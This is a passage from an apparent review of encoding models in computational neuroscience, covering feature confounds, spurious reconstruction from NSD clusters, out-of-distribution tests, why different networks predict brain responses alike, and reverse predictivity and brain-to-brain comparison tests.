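Better measurement would not fully solve the problem, because some features usually occur together. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, tested three explanations of responses in place-selective cortex, using 1,386 photographs and four volunteers. One set of features measured the amount of fine and coarse detail at different orientations. Another recorded how far away the main objects looked, from a foot or two to more than 100 feet. The third recorded which of 19 categories, such as buildings, sky or animals, appeared.

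All three sets of features predicted responses in the three place-selective areas. The categories predicted best in two of the areas and tied with distance in the third, and neither of the other sets explained anything that the categories did not. Lescroart and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to prefer any of the explanations, even though the common argument would favor the categories. Their reasons are that most of the variance was shared and that the categories weren't reliably ahead in every volunteer. Pictures of buildings tend to show distant objects and many straight edges, so a voxel that responds to any one of these properties will seem to respond to the others.

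The same study shows that a fitted weight can be misleading. In the category model, V1 responds strongly to fruit and vegetables, probably because pictures of them differ from others in contrast and detail, which V1 is known to respond to.

Researchers could instead use artificial pictures that vary one feature at a time. Lescroart and colleagues object that the visual system is nonlinear, so its responses to a narrow range of pictures may not generalize to others. Natural photographs cover a more realistic range, but their features are correlated, and collecting more photographs doesn't remove the correlations.

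### About 40 kinds of scene

NSD has tens of thousands of photographs, but they are less varied than one might expect. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, mapped the photographs by the CLIP embeddings of their captions and found about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by one word, such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". Many test photographs also closely resembled training photographs in subject and layout.

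Two well-known decoding methods predict CLIP features from a volunteer's brain activity, then give these features to an image generator, which produces realistic pictures of what the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether such predictions work for new kinds of content by removing a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data. For many clusters, the predicted features were never closest to the correct cluster, although guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Predictions were far more accurate when a training set of the same size included the cluster.

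A more lenient score hid this failure. When the researchers tested only whether a prediction was closer to the correct picture than to another test picture, predictions often beat chance even for clusters missing from the training data. The researchers also scrambled the brain data so that it was unrelated to the pictures, and still got convincing results by generating five images for each test picture and keeping the best match, as one of the original studies had done. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of mental-image reconstruction, warns that standard scores may not detect the problem, because an image typical of the right category can score well.

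The mathematics applies to encoding models too. Shirakawa and colleagues show that a ridge regression's prediction is always a weighted sum of the training examples:

*ŷ* = Σ *m<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>*

In an encoding model, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the voxel's response to training photograph *i*, and the weight *m<sub>i</sub>* depends on how the new photograph's features relate to those of the training photographs. If the new photograph shows a giraffe and the training set contains many giraffes, the model can predict the response well by roughly averaging the responses to them. This works whether the features record long necks, brown patches or the word "giraffe".

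However, clusters don't explain everything. When Shirakawa and colleagues compared predicted features with those of the test picture and all 8,859 training pictures, CLIP features almost never identified the test picture, while features from VGG19, an older object-recognition network, did so moderately often. The scans therefore contain information that distinguishes similar photographs, and some features can use it.

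### Predictions for unusual images

If an encoding model captures what a brain area represents, it should also predict responses to pictures unlike those used to fit it. Gifford and colleagues tested this in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*. They scanned the eight NSD volunteers again while showing them 284 images, including visual noise, spiral patterns, single words, and scenes turned upside down or reduced to line drawings. They then used models fitted to the ordinary NSD photographs to predict the new responses.

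The models did clearly worse on the new images in both early and high-level areas, even relative to the noise ceiling. The drop appeared with several networks and types of regression. It also remained when the team fitted and tested the models on separate scan sessions, although separating the sessions lowered the explained variance for ordinary photographs by 6.5 percentage points. So part of the usual NSD score seems to come from something that responses in the same session share.

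How badly the models failed depended on the type of image. Models based on a vision transformer explained about 40% of the explainable variance for altered scenes, similar to their result for ordinary photographs, but only 13% for spirals. The models tended to score lower on types of image whose brain responses were further from those to NSD photographs (rank correlation −0.36). When the team held out the most distinctive of 15 clusters of NSD responses, the models did worse on these unusual natural photographs than on ordinary test photographs, but better than on the synthetic images.

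Unusual images can also change which network predicts best. On ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50 trained with labels predicted responses in high-level areas better than MoCo, which has the same architecture but was trained without labels. On the synthetic images, MoCo predicted better in both early and high-level areas. Gifford and colleagues suggest that this may be because MoCo's training included blurred and greyscale copies of pictures, which look more like the synthetic images. If so, MoCo may have predicted better partly because the images were less unusual for it.

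The synthetic images also changed a claim about how visual areas are organised. According to Gifford and colleagues, Ghislain St-Yves and others used them to compare models in which V1 to V4 form a hierarchy with models in which they don't. The non-hierarchical models predicted the responses best, whereas the two kinds of model had differed much less on ordinary photographs. This weakens any argument for a hierarchy that rests only on prediction scores for ordinary photographs.

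Prediction scores drop similarly when the test films differ from the training films. *TRIBE* (2025), which won a contest for predicting fMRI responses to films, averaged 0.32 on a new season of the sitcom *Friends* and 0.21 on films unlike those used for training. It scored 0.17 on silent Charlie Chaplin films. These scores are still well above zero, so some of what the model learned carries over to other material.

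A drop of this kind doesn't show what went wrong. The network may represent unusual images differently from the brain, or its features may be suitable but the regression may have learned weights that only work for ordinary scenes. The experiment with synthetic images also used different timing and tasks from NSD, which could account for some of the drop. The synthetic images mostly drive early visual areas, so they are a weaker test of claims about meaning in high-level cortex.

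### What happens during one fMRI response

Even with perfect features and fully varied pictures, fMRI would still combine different stages of the brain's response. *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022) reports that, for NSD, the scanner recorded the whole brain only once every 1.6 seconds.

Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, long enough for a volunteer to recognise a man eating pizza, look for other details, decide whether the photograph was familiar and silently name what it showed. All of this can change activity in visual cortex through attention and feedback from other areas. If text features improve the prediction, visual cortex may well contain information about meaning at some point during those three seconds. But the improvement can't show whether visual cortex computed that information itself or received it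 later from other areas.

EEG can help with this because it is faster than fMRI. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) used EEG and found that vision features made their largest separate contribution earlier than language features did. The study used the same two sets of features at every moment, so even if one set measures its content better than the other, that can't by itself explain the difference in timing. But EEG can't establish that the late contribution comes from visual cortex, so it complements fMRI.

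### Controls for each problem

| Possible cause of the result | Control |
|---|---|
| Some features measure their content better than others | Match obvious differences such as length, build the features in several ways, and report the score of every model as well as the gains |
| The length or style of a text predicts responses | Scramble the content words, and test simple word counts alone |
| Two features occur together | Choose pictures that show one without the other |
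| Test pictures resemble training pictures | Hold out whole clusters of similar scenes |
| The weights only work for ordinary scenes | Test the same people on unusual images in a separate session |
| An image generator produces plausible pictures by itself | Give it shuffled brain data and apply the same selection |
| Attention, feedback or naming changes the response | Record activity in milliseconds, and vary the task while keeping the pictures the same |

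Researchers can run several of these controls without new scans, using the existing NSD data to hold out clusters, rebuild text features and test word counts. In the synthetic dataset, volunteers did two tasks with the same images. In one they watched for changes in a small dot, and in the other they judged whether they had just seen the same image. Gifford and colleagues combined the data from both tasks, but researchers can analyse them separately to see how much the task matters.

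Separating features that usually occur together will mostly require new pictures. *LAION-fMRI benchmark* (KartikP, 2026) proposed adding to Brain-Score a 7-tesla dataset with a broad range of natural images and built-in tests on unusual ones. Researchers will also have to look for specific pictures, such as close-ups of buildings and distant views without buildings, because variety alone won't separate buildings from distance or straight edges.

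## Why do very different networks score alike?

Distance and straight edges can predict the same voxels because they occur together in photographs. Whole networks can be just as hard to tell apart. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, scored 15 convolutional networks and transformers on recordings from macaques. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 in IT and no more than 0.023 in V2 and V4. The few networks that stood out in V1 had a first stage designed to imitate it.

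Perhaps regression is too permissive and gives high scores to networks with quite different features. If so, networks that score alike should differ on other measures, and in tests where researchers know which network is correct, a wrong one should sometimes score higher. Or perhaps the networks have converged on the same features. In that case, features that many networks share should match the brain better than features peculiar to one network, and the networks should still look similar when compared without regression.

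### What a weighted sum can't distinguish

Suppose network A has one unit for the size of an object, *s*, and another for animacy, *a*, which is positive for animals and negative for inanimate things. Network B has one unit for the sum, *s* + *a*, and one for the difference, *s* − *a*. A voxel's response is 3*s* + *a*. Regression predicts it perfectly from network A with weights of 3 and 1, and also from network B with weights of 2 and 1, because 2(*s* + *a*) + (*s* − *a*) = 3*s* + *a*.

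The same holds for any reversible linear mixing of the features. If network A's features form the table *X* and network B's form *XM*, where *M* is an invertible matrix, then the weights *M*⁻¹*b* give network B the same predictions that the weights *b* give network A, since *XMM*⁻¹*b* = *Xb*. With more pictures than features and no penalty on the weights, the two networks therefore get identical scores for every voxel, even though only network A has a unit for animacy.

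Some of this tolerance is useful, because *M* could equally describe the difference between two animals, whose neurons rarely match one to one. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) notes that linear regression can handle such variation, but that its flexibility may make it worse at distinguishing between neural mechanisms.

Linear regression can't fit every response, though. If a voxel responds to large animals and small objects, its response follows the product of size and animacy, *s* × *a*, which no weighted sum of *s* and *a* can reproduce. Both networks contain the information needed to compute this product, but only a network that has already computed something like it would score well.

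Ridge regression weakens the equivalence less than one might expect. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) shows that its predictions depend on the features only through *XX*ᵀ, a table of how similar each pair of pictures is. Rotating the features leaves this table unchanged. Going from network A to network B rotates and reflects the features and doubles every entry in the table, but doubling the penalty cancels out that change. Since researchers choose the penalty by cross-validation, the two networks would normally still get the same score.

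Under ridge regression, the scores differ when one network represents a property more weakly than the other. Suppose network C has units for *s* and 0.1*a*. Ordinary regression makes up for the weak unit with a weight ten times as large, but ridge regression penalises large weights. With a penalty of 1 and 100 pictures in which size and animacy are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, ridge regression keeps 99% of both weights for network A, but only 50% of the animacy weight for network C. For a voxel that responds equally to size and animacy, network A explains nearly all the variance and network C about 87%.

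Standardising the units would give network C the same score as network A. It wouldn't help if the network encoded animacy weakly across several units, such as *s* + 0.1*a* and *s* − 0.1*a*.

### Eigenvalues and alignment

Canatar and colleagues apply a general theory of this effect to brain prediction. They describe each independent direction *i* in a layer's activations by two numbers. One is its eigenvalue σ<sub>*i*</sub>, here divided by the number of pictures. The other is its alignment *W<sub>i</sub>*, the share of the variance in the brain responses that follows that direction, and the alignments add up to 1. With *n* training pictures and a penalty λ, the expected squared error on new pictures, as a fraction of the total variance, is

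error = κ² / (1 − γ) × Σ *W<sub>i</sub>* / (*n*σ<sub>*i*</sub> + κ)²

where

κ = λ + κ Σ σ<sub>*i*</sub> / (*n*σ<sub>*i*</sub> + κ)

γ = Σ *n*σ<sub>*i*</sub>² / (*n*σ<sub>*i*</sub> + κ)²

Here κ is an effective penalty, somewhat larger than λ. It appears on both sides of its own equation, so it usually has to be found numerically. For network C, the eigenvalues are 1 for size and 0.01 for animacy. With 100 pictures and a penalty of 1, κ is about 1.015 and γ about 0.012. The formula then gives 0.01% of the size-related variance and 26% of the animacy-related variance as unexplained. A voxel that responds equally to both has an error of 0.13, consistent with the 87% above.

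A network can thus get a low error in different ways, which a single score can't distinguish. Its responses may vary strongly along many directions, so that few are hard to learn, or along only a few that happen to account for most of the brain's response.

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks, using recordings from macaques. Its predicted errors matched the actual ones with an *R*² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.90 in V1 and V2. The V1 and V2 result comes from only 135 pictures of textures. They also applied the theory as if brain responses had no noise.

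They then calculated the prediction error for a layer with one network's eigenvalues and another's alignment. For a ResNet-50, the trained network's alignment gave a much lower error in IT than the untrained network's, whichever eigenvalues they used. So training helps mainly by making the directions in the network match the brain's responses better, rather than by making the activations vary along more directions.

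To compare networks with similar errors, the team measured how the error is spread over directions. Write *e<sub>i</sub>* for the part of the error that comes from direction *i*. Then

*R* = √(Σ *e<sub>i</sub>*²), *D* = (Σ *e<sub>i</sub>*)² / Σ *e<sub>i</sub>*², and error = *R*√*D*

If an error of 0.20 comes entirely from one direction, *R* is 0.20 and *D* is 1. If the same error comes from four directions contributing 0.05 each, *R* is 0.10 and *D* is 4. The team compared ordinary networks with ones trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. In V2, V4 and IT, the two kinds had similar errors, but the resistant networks' error came from fewer directions. This is direct evidence that networks with similar scores can have different representations. But the networks covered a narrower range of *R* and *D* than the team had expected, so they may also have more in common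 than the theory requires.

### Does dimensionality drive the score?

Effective dimensionality summarises how many directions a layer uses, and a common formula for it is

(Σ σ<sub>*i*</sub>)² / Σ σ<sub>*i*</sub>²

For network A it is 2, and for network C, which barely varies along the animacy direction, about 1.02.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner argue that a network's effective dimensionality largely determines how well it predicts high-level visual cortex. A network with many dimensions is likely to include some that help, while a network with only one can score well only if that dimension is exactly right. They measured effective dimensionality in 568 convolutional layers, mostly from ResNets. Layers with more dimensions predicted macaque IT better, and the trend was similar for human high-level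 visual cortex.

Differences in number of units, depth or type of training don't explain the trend. It held among copies of the same layer, which have the same number of units and the same depth, and it held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It also appeared with RSA. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) had earlier found no correlation in IT between a layer's score and its raw number of features, so having more units doesn't seem to be enough.

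Other results conflict with this. Canatar and colleagues found that effective dimensionality tracked prediction error poorly in their data, as their theory implies, because the measure leaves out alignment. Conwell and colleagues found no link across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture and normalisation change the eigenvalues in ways unrelated to what a network has learned, so comparisons should be limited to similar architectures. They also average each feature over image positions before computing effective dimensionality, whereas Conwell and colleagues did not.

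The reply may well be right, but if dimensionality isn't comparable between a transformer and a convolutional network, it can't explain why the two get similar scores. Elmoznino and Bonner add that high-dimensional networks should generally predict better even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional, so the trend isn't evidence that networks and the brain share a high-dimensional code.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* that researchers never agreed on what makes a network a good model of the brain, adopted regression scores as a substitute, and then selected networks to maximise them. In their view, the field has mostly rediscovered which features suit linear regression. They call this a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it.

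Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete's concern grew out of work on grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a regular lattice of places. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, they report that networks trained to keep track of their own position almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers choose a particular training target that produces them. Even then, the units lack key properties of real grid cells. Yet such networks had predicted recordings from mice very well. As a possible explanation, Schaeffer and his colleagues cite three laboratories, working on different species and senses, that each found better predictions from networks with more dimensions. Yamins and Ganguli co-wrote a reply disputing that grid cells emerge only under such fragile conditions.

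Correlations between dimensionality and scores can't show that scores reflect only dimensionality. Swapping eigenvalues and alignment gives better evidence, and for IT it points to alignment as the explanation. Networks have to match something about the brain's responses to score well. But the warning about selection is fair, because choosing the best of hundreds of layers favours whatever properties raise regression scores.

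Cueva (2024) optimised synthetic data directly to resemble recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates. When similarity was measured with linear regression, the synthetic data could score highly without encoding variables that mattered for the animals' tasks. Ordinary networks are not optimised this directly, so the result shows that high scores can be misleading, but not how often they are for those networks.

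### A known network in place of the brain

Han and colleagues tested whether prediction scores can identify a network's architecture by replacing the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew. They used six candidate networks to predict the target's activations: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across positions and across features. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target. It was usually trained on the same images but started from different random weights. For MLP-Mixer, they also tested an exact copy of the target.

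The conditions were much easier than in a real experiment. The target had no noise, the team could use 3,000 units from each layer, and the correct architecture was always among the candidates. With 3,200 pictures of objects, ridge regression ranked the correct architecture first for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, it ranked another architecture first. When ResNet18 was the target, CORnet-S sometimes predicted it best, which would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the target had recurrent connections.

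These mistakes could mean either that regression is too permissive or that the two networks had learned the same features. A second measure helps to separate these possibilities. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA and fits no weights. For two tables of centred features, *X* and *Y*, it is

‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so it gives networks A and B a perfect score of 1. It gives networks A and C only 0.71, although unpenalised regression would predict either one perfectly from the other. In the experiment with six candidates, CKA ranked the correct architecture first every time. The features must therefore have differed in at least some of the layers where regression picked the wrong architecture.

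CKA isn't reliably better, however. Han and colleagues also tested whether scores can be used to identify a network's general type of architecture when that exact network isn't among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of VGG13, ResNet34 and a large transformer. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly in 10 of the target layers with regression, or in 15 with CKA. In most other layers the averages differed significantly, but the groups still overlapped a good deal, so a researcher who tested only a few networks could easily pick the wrong type.

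The pictures matter as well. To measure how clearly the correct architecture stood out, the team used

(*m* − *u*) / (*m* + *u*)

where *m* is its score and *u* the average score of the others. The result was lower for pictures of texture and noise than for objects or natural photographs, even in early layers, although researchers often use such textures to test V1 and V2. Measuring all the units in a layer also helped CKA. Some of the apparent permissiveness therefore comes from the experiment and not from the measure.

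AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Han and colleagues infer from this that scores may be close to the limit of what they can reveal about architecture. Single units in a network and multi-unit activity in the brain may not be equally easy to predict, so the comparison needs some caution. Still, it would be hard to argue from this score that the brain resembles AlexNet less than a second AlexNet does.

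### Dimensions that networks and brains share

Elmoznino and Bonner note that copies of a network that start from different random weights converge on similar high-variance components, the directions along which their activations vary most, but end up with different low-variance ones.

Chen and Bonner extended this comparison to networks with different architectures and tasks in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They measured how well other networks and human fMRI responses could each predict the individual dimensions of a network. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the ones most similar to the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

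This result is what we'd expect if the networks converge on similar representations, and a purely permissive measure wouldn't obviously produce it. But a shared dimension may not be sophisticated. It could reflect some strong, simple property of the pictures, which would make it easy to predict from almost anything, including a brain scan.

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues selected some sentences and images that different networks represent similarly, and others that they represent differently. Networks matched brain responses better for the material on which they agreed. A fit flexible enough to predict anything should have done about equally well on both sets. But the material on which networks disagree may also be unusual in other ways, which could make the responses harder to predict.

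The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one possible explanation for convergence. It holds that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they approach the same statistical model of the world, whether they learn from images or text. To test this, Huh and colleagues checked whether captions have the same nearest neighbours in a language model as the matching pictures have in a vision network. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours.

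In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for shared dimensions in brain responses to the 515 NSD photographs that all eight volunteers saw. In areas V1 to V4, they found the response patterns across voxels that could be reliably predicted from one set of repeated viewings to another, and weighted each pattern by how consistent the prediction was. On average, three patterns accounted for 89% of the weight. Using other people's brain responses, they recovered 96% of the leading pattern and, after weighting, 87% of the first ten.

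The team then compared trained and untrained copies of the same architectures. In 29 cases, the two copies' prediction accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. But in 21 of these, the trained copy recovered more of the reliable patterns, by a margin larger than 90% of the differences between human brains that predicted equally well.

This partly supports both explanations. People share a small set of strong response patterns that a good network could also capture, but accuracy alone often doesn't show whether it has. The study covers only early and intermediate visual areas, so the number of patterns could be quite different in high-level cortex.

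### A small part of a language model

Paris and Finn (2026) found a similar result for language. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, they measured how much of a language model's activations it takes to predict brain responses to speech. They used fMRI scans of eight people who heard stories, and recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people who listened to a podcast or watched a film. The models were GPT-2 in two sizes, GPT-J, Llama 3, RoBERTa and a GPT-2 with random weights.

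Their method, reduced-rank regression, starts with an ordinary ridge regression from the activations *X* to the responses at all electrodes or voxels, which gives a weight matrix *W* and predictions *XW*. The predictions vary mostly along a few patterns across electrodes. If *V<sub>k</sub>* contains the *k* strongest patterns, the columns of *WV<sub>k</sub>* are the directions in the model's activations that produce them. Paris and Finn kept only these directions, fitted a new regression, and tested it on held-out parts of the recording.

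Between 1% and 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough to recover the full score. For the podcast, the average was 20 dimensions. Matching the full score usually took hundreds of principal components. Some of this difference is expected, because reduced-rank regression, unlike principal component analysis, uses brain data to choose its directions. But it does show that the directions that best predict the brain are not simply those along which a language model's representations vary most.

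The chosen directions also worked for people whose data was not used to choose them, although each new person needed a new regression from those directions to the brain. The directions transferred less well between datasets. Some of that loss seems to come from the different words in the podcast, film and stories, since principal components transferred poorly between the same datasets.

This is good evidence that people's responses have something in common, but weaker evidence that language models have converged. Paris and Finn found a separate set of directions for each model and didn't test whether different models' directions contain the same information. The low-rank result also held for the GPT-2 with random weights, so needing few dimensions isn't by itself evidence of learned features. Paris and Finn also acknowledge that the recordings may contain so little usable signal that a few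 dozen dimensions would be enough for any model.

It is also unclear what the directions represent. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to read from the directions than from an equal number of principal components, at least when there were few dimensions. In some cases the loudness of the speech was also easier to read, although the models received only a transcript. The directions must have preserved something in the words that correlates with loudness. They may therefore be shared across listeners without being specifically about meaning.

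### How both explanations can be true

The error formula suggests that both accounts can be true. With few training pictures, regression learns mainly from the directions in which a network's responses vary strongly, which networks tend to share. Networks differ more in their weak directions, but these have little effect on the score, especially when the brain data are noisy. Similar scores can then reflect both a real overlap in the strongest features and a failure to detect differences in the weaker ones.

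Visual cortex may represent more than the strong directions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) sorts photographs along dimensions of one person's V1 responses, up to the 1,024th dimension. On some of the first few dimensions, the photographs at one extreme have something obvious in common, such as flowers in vases, probably because they share simpler visual features. The later dimensions have no pattern that a person can readily name. A network could fail to represent many of these later dimensions and still score well.

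Changing the measure can reveal some differences between networks that score alike. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that trained networks are generally easier to tell from random ones when the regression may use only a few units. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), another measure of alignment distinguished networks much more clearly than ridge regression did on 141 neurons from MT, an area that responds to motion.

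Larger datasets could also help test why networks score alike. Canatar and colleagues point out that weak directions matter more as the number of training pictures grows, so the ranking of networks may change. If networks tie today because regression can't yet detect their differences, their scores should spread apart with more pictures and less noise. The scores should stay close if the networks share their weak features too.

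## Which tests separate networks that score alike?

Researchers can tell such networks apart using existing recordings as well as larger datasets. They have proposed comparing a network with other brains, predicting the network's activity from the brain's, checking how brain regions relate to one another, and identifying which parts of a response a network predicts. Another proposal restricts the regression to mappings that also work between two animals.

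### Comparison with other brains

Even another brain may not reach the noise ceiling. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also report how well one brain matches another. A network passes the paper's test if it differs from a brain no more than two brains differ from each other. The test adds internal activity to the behaviour that Turing's original test compared, and a model of a whole organism has to pass on both.

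The researcher chooses a measure, such as ridge regression or RSA, and applies it to every pair of animals, then to the network paired with each animal. A statistical test compares the two sets of scores. The network passes if the sets don't differ significantly and its distances from the animals aren't systematically larger than the distances between animals.

For this to be fair, the scores need a correction for noise on both sides. When one brain predicts another, the predictors are noisy as well as the responses. A network's activations have no such noise, although its fitted weights still depend on noisy data. Feather and colleagues therefore use

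corrected score = *r* / √(*m* × *t*)

where *r* is the correlation between predictions and responses, *m* is the agreement between predictions made from two separate halves of the repeats, and *t* is the agreement between the two halves of the target's own responses. If *r* is 0.40, *m* is 0.80 and *t* is 0.50, the corrected score is about 0.63.

By this standard, networks are closer to the goal than noise ceilings suggest. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best networks reach about 90% of the agreement between brains on common benchmarks for macaque IT and human visual cortex. The figure is similar for mouse visual cortex. Networks still fall clearly short in human auditory cortex, language areas and a part of the macaque frontal lobe. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers need new benchmarks more than slightly better scores on the old ones.

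A network can also pass because the data are poor. If the recordings include too few neurons or pictures, the animals will seem to match each other badly, so the network can pass with a lower score. Having too few animals also makes it easier to pass. With two macaques and one score per comparison, there are two scores between animals and two between the network and an animal. The smallest two-sided *P* value that a rank test can give for two groups of two is 0.33, so no network could fail the significance test, however different it was from the animals. Feather and colleagues recommend measuring how the agreement between animals grows as neurons, pictures and repeats are added, which would at least show whether the reference is too low.

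The best networks in the video study by Höfling and colleagues already met this standard in almost every region with ridge regression, but not with RSA. Feather and colleagues suggest that a network may beat a single brain because it resembles an average brain, without any one person's peculiarities. A simpler explanation is that the other person's scans are noisy. To reduce this noise, Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine people's. This set a substantially higher target, which they think may be more meaningful.

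Whichever reference researchers use, the test can't rank the networks that pass.

### Predicting the network from the brain

In an ordinary encoding model, a network can score well even when IT doesn't represent many of its features. Suppose 20 of a network's 100 units track things that IT also represents, and the other 80 track background details that IT doesn't. The regression can give those 80 units weights near zero and still predict IT well. If the researcher instead predicts each unit from the IT recordings, those 80 units will score poorly.

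*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, tested how well IT activity recorded from macaques predicts the units in a network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds, and another 300 of the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often had many units that IT activity couldn't predict. Between monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

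Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of IT, so a network unit might be unpredictable simply because the neurons that share its feature weren't recorded. The recordings compared between monkeys were also sparse but predicted each other symmetrically, so sparse recording doesn't by itself produce an asymmetry. This control is incomplete, though, because two sets of IT sites probably both pick up the strongest and most widespread signals, whereas researchers can read every unit in a network, including those with rare or weak features.

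Testing a network with known features could help settle this. The study's software, which Muzellec describes on *Software & Code*, can also predict one network from another. Researchers could record from only a few hundred units in one copy of a network and try to predict all the units in a second copy. If many units in the second copy were still unpredictable, sampling would have to account for some of the asymmetry between networks and monkeys.

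Muzellec and Kar also linked the result to behaviour. Their conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques that had to tell the ten objects apart, two at a time. They also collected choices from 80 people. In AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, the 10% of units that IT responses predicted best gave better predictions of both species' performance than the 10% they predicted worst.

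This suggests that the units IT can predict aren't an arbitrary subset. But if monkeys use IT to recognise objects, we should expect units that track IT to also track which objects monkeys find hard. Among IT neurons too, those that another monkey's IT predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour. So the link to behaviour supports dividing units into shared and unshared ones, but it isn't independent evidence of how a network solves the task.

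The talk abstract *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that larger capacity and single-task training improved the prediction of IT from the network but made the network harder to predict from IT. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks could improve prediction in both directions.

### A combined score and its limits

To summarise both directions, Muzellec and Kar use the harmonic mean. If *F* is the share of variance in the brain that the network explains (the forward score) and *R* is the share of variance in the network that the brain explains (the reverse score), the combined score is

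2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

A forward score of 0.5 and a reverse score of 0.2 have a harmonic mean of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, while their ordinary average is 0.35. A network that scores 0.35 in both directions has the same ordinary average but a higher harmonic mean, 0.35, because its scores are balanced.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to raise this score through training in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50 networks without labels, using SimCLR, and controlled how quickly the variance in one layer fell from one principal component to the next. They assumed that the variance of component *i* is proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>. With α at 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α at 1.5 it has about 3% of the first's variance. They added a penalty proportional to the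 difference between the layer's α and a target value.

The next test used 168 recording sites in macaque IT and 3,200 pictures, with only the more reliable sites kept. In the networks with the steepest fall in variance, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%, and the combined score rose from about 20% to 31%.

Kostousov and colleagues describe the networks' loss in forward prediction of IT as modest, but their other figures suggest it was large. The reverse score rose from 12% to 29% and the combined score from 20% to 31%, which would mean the forward score fell from around 60% to around 33%. These forward scores are rough estimates because they are calculated from rounded figures.

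Reverse prediction may also have improved simply because the layer's effective dimensionality fell as α rose. A layer with fewer independent features has fewer that IT could fail to predict. A network that represented only the size of an object would have a perfect reverse score if it shared that feature with IT. The reverse score should therefore be read alongside the forward score, and it is better to report both than only their harmonic mean.

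The experiment shows that training can change the asymmetry. It also gives some evidence against simply copying the brain's statistics, because the combined score kept improving after α passed 1, the value that earlier work reported for visual cortex. Kostousov and colleagues tested only one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings. They don't attribute the changes to α alone, because the strength of the penalty affected forward prediction even among networks with a similar α.

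### Relations between brain regions

A network can also match a region for the wrong reasons if the layer that predicts the region predicts every other region equally well. Höfling and colleagues propose to detect this with alignment patterns. The pattern for V1 is the list of scores they get when they use one person's V1 activity to predict another person's activity in each of 19 visual regions, including V1, V2 and V4. They make the same kind of list for the network layer that best matches V1 and correlate the two lists.

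Suppose V1 activity in one brain matches V1, V4 and a face-selective region in another with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. A network layer that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the same regions has a correlation of 1 with this pattern. A layer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0, although it matches V1 just as well. Because correlation ignores the overall level, a layer that scores 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 would also have a correlation of 1. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to do well on both the ordinary score and the pattern correlation.

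The patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between regions. For V1, V2, V3 and three regions of the dorsal stream, they also resembled the brain's wiring more than expected by chance. The team estimated that wiring from diffusion MRI scans of 1,065 other people. The resemblance makes it less likely that the patterns are just a product of the video experiment.

No network reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The networks with the best ordinary scores often didn't reproduce the patterns best, and V-JEPA 2, which had the highest overall score, matched the patterns of most regions poorly. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be statistically close to the best on both ordinary score and pattern match, far fewer networks qualified for most regions, and V-JEPA 2 no longer qualified for most of them.

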